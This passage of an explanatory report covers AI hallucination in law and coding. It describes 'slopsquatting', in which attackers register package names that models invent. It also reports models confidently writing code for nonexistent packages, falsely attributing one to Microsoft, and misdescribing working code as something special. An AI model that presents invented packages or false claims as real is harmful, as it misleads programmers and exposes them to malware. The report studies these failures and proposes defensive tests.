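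Checking whether a case exists is simpler than checking a diagnosis. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. A 2026 change to one US state's court rules, quoted by the UNC library, requires people who file documents to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The second requirement matters because searching for a case's name won't reveal that a real case says something other than what the filing claims. Hicks also warns of arguments that use real law but hurt the client in ways that are easy to miss.

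### Packages that models make up

Programmers install packages of shared code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code that depends on a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails with an error, so many of these inventions do no more harm than wasting a few minutes.

That protection disappears if somebody registers the invented name. An attacker can find names that models tend to invent, then publish harmful code under one of them. If a model later suggests that name and a programmer tries to install the package, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the programmer's computer, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

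Spracklen and colleagues (2025) provide the baseline for how often models invent package names, which Churilov (2026) summarises in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were to packages that did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names, 81% of which were each invented by only one model.

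Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 replies. A package name counted as invented only if it was missing from the live registry in two checks at least 12 hours apart, or if someone had registered it after the model suggested it. The questions don't ask about invented packages, so the models invented these names unprompted.

| Model | Share of package references | Share of replies | Declined or gave no usable code |
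|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by one measure and the lowest by the other, largely because it gave no usable code in almost a third of its replies. Even the low rates add up. If 3% of replies contain an invented package and the replies are independent, the chance of meeting at least one in 50 requests is

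1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

The newer models look slightly better than the commercial models of 2024, but the two studies checked names differently. Earlier methods counted some correct code as errors, such as packages whose name in code differs from their name in the registry, and Churilov removed these cases. With the older method, the five newer models have rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, which is no improvement on the 5.2% for the 2024 commercial models. DeepSeek's result suggests that the strongest open models have caught up with closed ones, though smaller open models may still be much worse.

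### How often attackers use the names

People rarely register the names that models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months. At least one carried malware, which npm removed. Most of the others were published packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect, and some may have been registered by researchers or defenders to stop attackers from using the names.

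At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had already taken down. The repeated suggestions and the registrations are documented, but the study records no programmer who installed malware on a model's advice, so on this evidence successful attacks remain only a possibility.

The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. Outsiders can't register every name, because npm reserves some for particular organisations and PyPI blocks others. Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake for six months, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of the 87 published names, while 2 of 101 similar unpublished names were registered. That is reassuring, but the study had so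 few names that it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

Looking up every package in the registry before installing it stops only names that nobody has registered, and those do little damage anyway. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, studied coding models that run on a programmer's own computer and supplemented the lookup with a classifier, which flags suspicious packages based on ten features of their names and registry records. Half of the packages that the combined system flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so an existence check alone would have approved them. A flag is a good reason for a person to inspect a package, though it doesn't prove that the package is harmful.

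### When programmers ask for the impossible

A programmer may also supply the false name, after misremembering it or reading it in a document that a model wrote. Dasu and colleagues wrote impossible requests to measure how often models accept such names. The 17 open models they tested, with 6.7 to 671 billion weights, answered 54% of the requests with code that had no basis in reality. The next table shows which results improved with model size.

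| Model size (weights) | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models seem to learn which tasks are impossible in theory, since textbooks explain why no program can do them. They can't learn which packages don't exist in the same way, because no textbook lists them. The comparison between larger and smaller models is imperfect because Dasu and colleagues ran the smaller ones in a compressed form.

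DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, accepted all 22 nonexistent npm and Rust packages. For one, it wrote an installation command, a set of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall rate at 23%, attributed another to Microsoft. A false attribution like this is especially misleading because it gives the programmer a reason not to check whether the package exists.

A registry check can catch these replies if the code tries to install the package, but not if the code never uses the invented thing. In 18% of hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features, the model wrote ordinary working code but described it falsely. The same can happen with an invented algorithm. Asked for the nonexistent "Zeta-Gradient BFS", a model could write a normal breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network, and give it the new name. The program would run and pass its tests,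 but its users would believe it had a special property it lacks, which could matter a great deal if that property is security.

Models accepted misspelled names of real packages, a more obvious error, only 14% of the time, compared with 94% for correctly spelled but nonexistent npm packages. The rate was 64% when the request asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, which could account for some of the gap. If the gap holds, coding systems that turn routine work tickets into prompts are at greater risk than chat windows where people ask questions. If such a system also installs packages by itself, no programmer is there to notice a strange name.

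In 19% of the hallucinations, the model's response included a warning that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, followed by the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a tool could stop whenever a response contains such a warning, or ask whether the task is possible before requesting code. PhantomBench's results support asking separately, since models are much better at flagging a doubtful name when asked whether it exists.

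### What an organisation can measure before deployment

Omar and colleagues propose planted medical terms as a test that hospitals, developers and regulators could run before a system reaches patients. The same approach works for a law firm or a software company, provided that the test resembles the product and its users. Buying a model trained for the field is no substitute, because two of the three specialist models in PhantomBench did worse on invented terms than their general counterparts. A reasonable test would have these steps:

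1. **Make invented names from the field's own vocabulary.** A hospital could recombine the names on its drug list, and a law firm could do the same with parties and courts. Testers should search for each name again before every run and keep the list private.
2. **Match them with rare real names.** These should be similar in length and style, such as seldom-used drugs or minor cases, with answers that an expert has confirmed.
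3. **Ask both existence and attribute questions.** The test should also place some names inside realistic notes, briefs or work tickets, where users would meet them.
4. **Run the whole product.** This means the real instructions, documents and search tools, including searches that return nothing and searches that return irrelevant pages.
5. **Mark the two sets differently.** For invented names, testers should separate abstentions, answers with a warning and confident answers. For real names, they should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals.
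6. **Check unprompted names too.** Testers should give the product ordinary tasks and look up every drug, case or package in its replies.

A test of a remedy such as a warning prompt needs real names as well as invented ones, to measure how many good answers the remedy loses. Suppose that a product receives 100,000 questions and that 100 of them concern something that doesn't exist. A warning that lowers the hallucination rate on these from 40% to 10% prevents 30 false answers. If it also makes the product wrongly decline 2% of the other 99,900 questions, users lose about 2,000 good answers. The warning is then worthwhile only if a false answer does at least 67 times as much harm as a lost one.

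Testers should prefer many different names to many repetitions of a few. In Dasu and colleagues' study, the request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model only 15%. In the orthodontic test, whether a reply could change treatment depended even more strongly on the question, partly because of the coding rules. If each question gets *m* replies and the correlation between replies to the same question is ρ, then *n* replies are worth about

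*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With five replies per question and the ρ of 0.83 that Allaf and Ozcan report for errors that could change treatment, their 500 replies carry about as much information as 116 independent ones.

Even if a product makes no mistakes on *n* independent invented names, its true error rate on names of that kind could be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 200 names, that is 1.5%.

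Even a large and careful test can't say how many people a product will harm. The expected number of harmful events is roughly

*N* × *q* × *h* × (1 − *c*) × *d*,

where *N* is the number of questions and *q* the share that concern something nonexistent. The test measures only *h*, the hallucination rate on those questions. The share of false answers that someone catches is *c*, and *d* is the share of uncaught ones that cause harm. Take the same 100,000 questions with a *q* of 0.1% and an *h* of 40%, and suppose that *d* is 10%. If colleagues catch 90% of the 40 false answers, the expected number of harmful events is 0.4. If they catch only half, it is 2, although the product's test score is exactly the same.

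An organisation can estimate *q* by reading a sample of its users' questions. To estimate *c* and *d*, it must follow what people do with the answers, through incident reports or a supervised trial in which experts review the answers before anyone acts on them.
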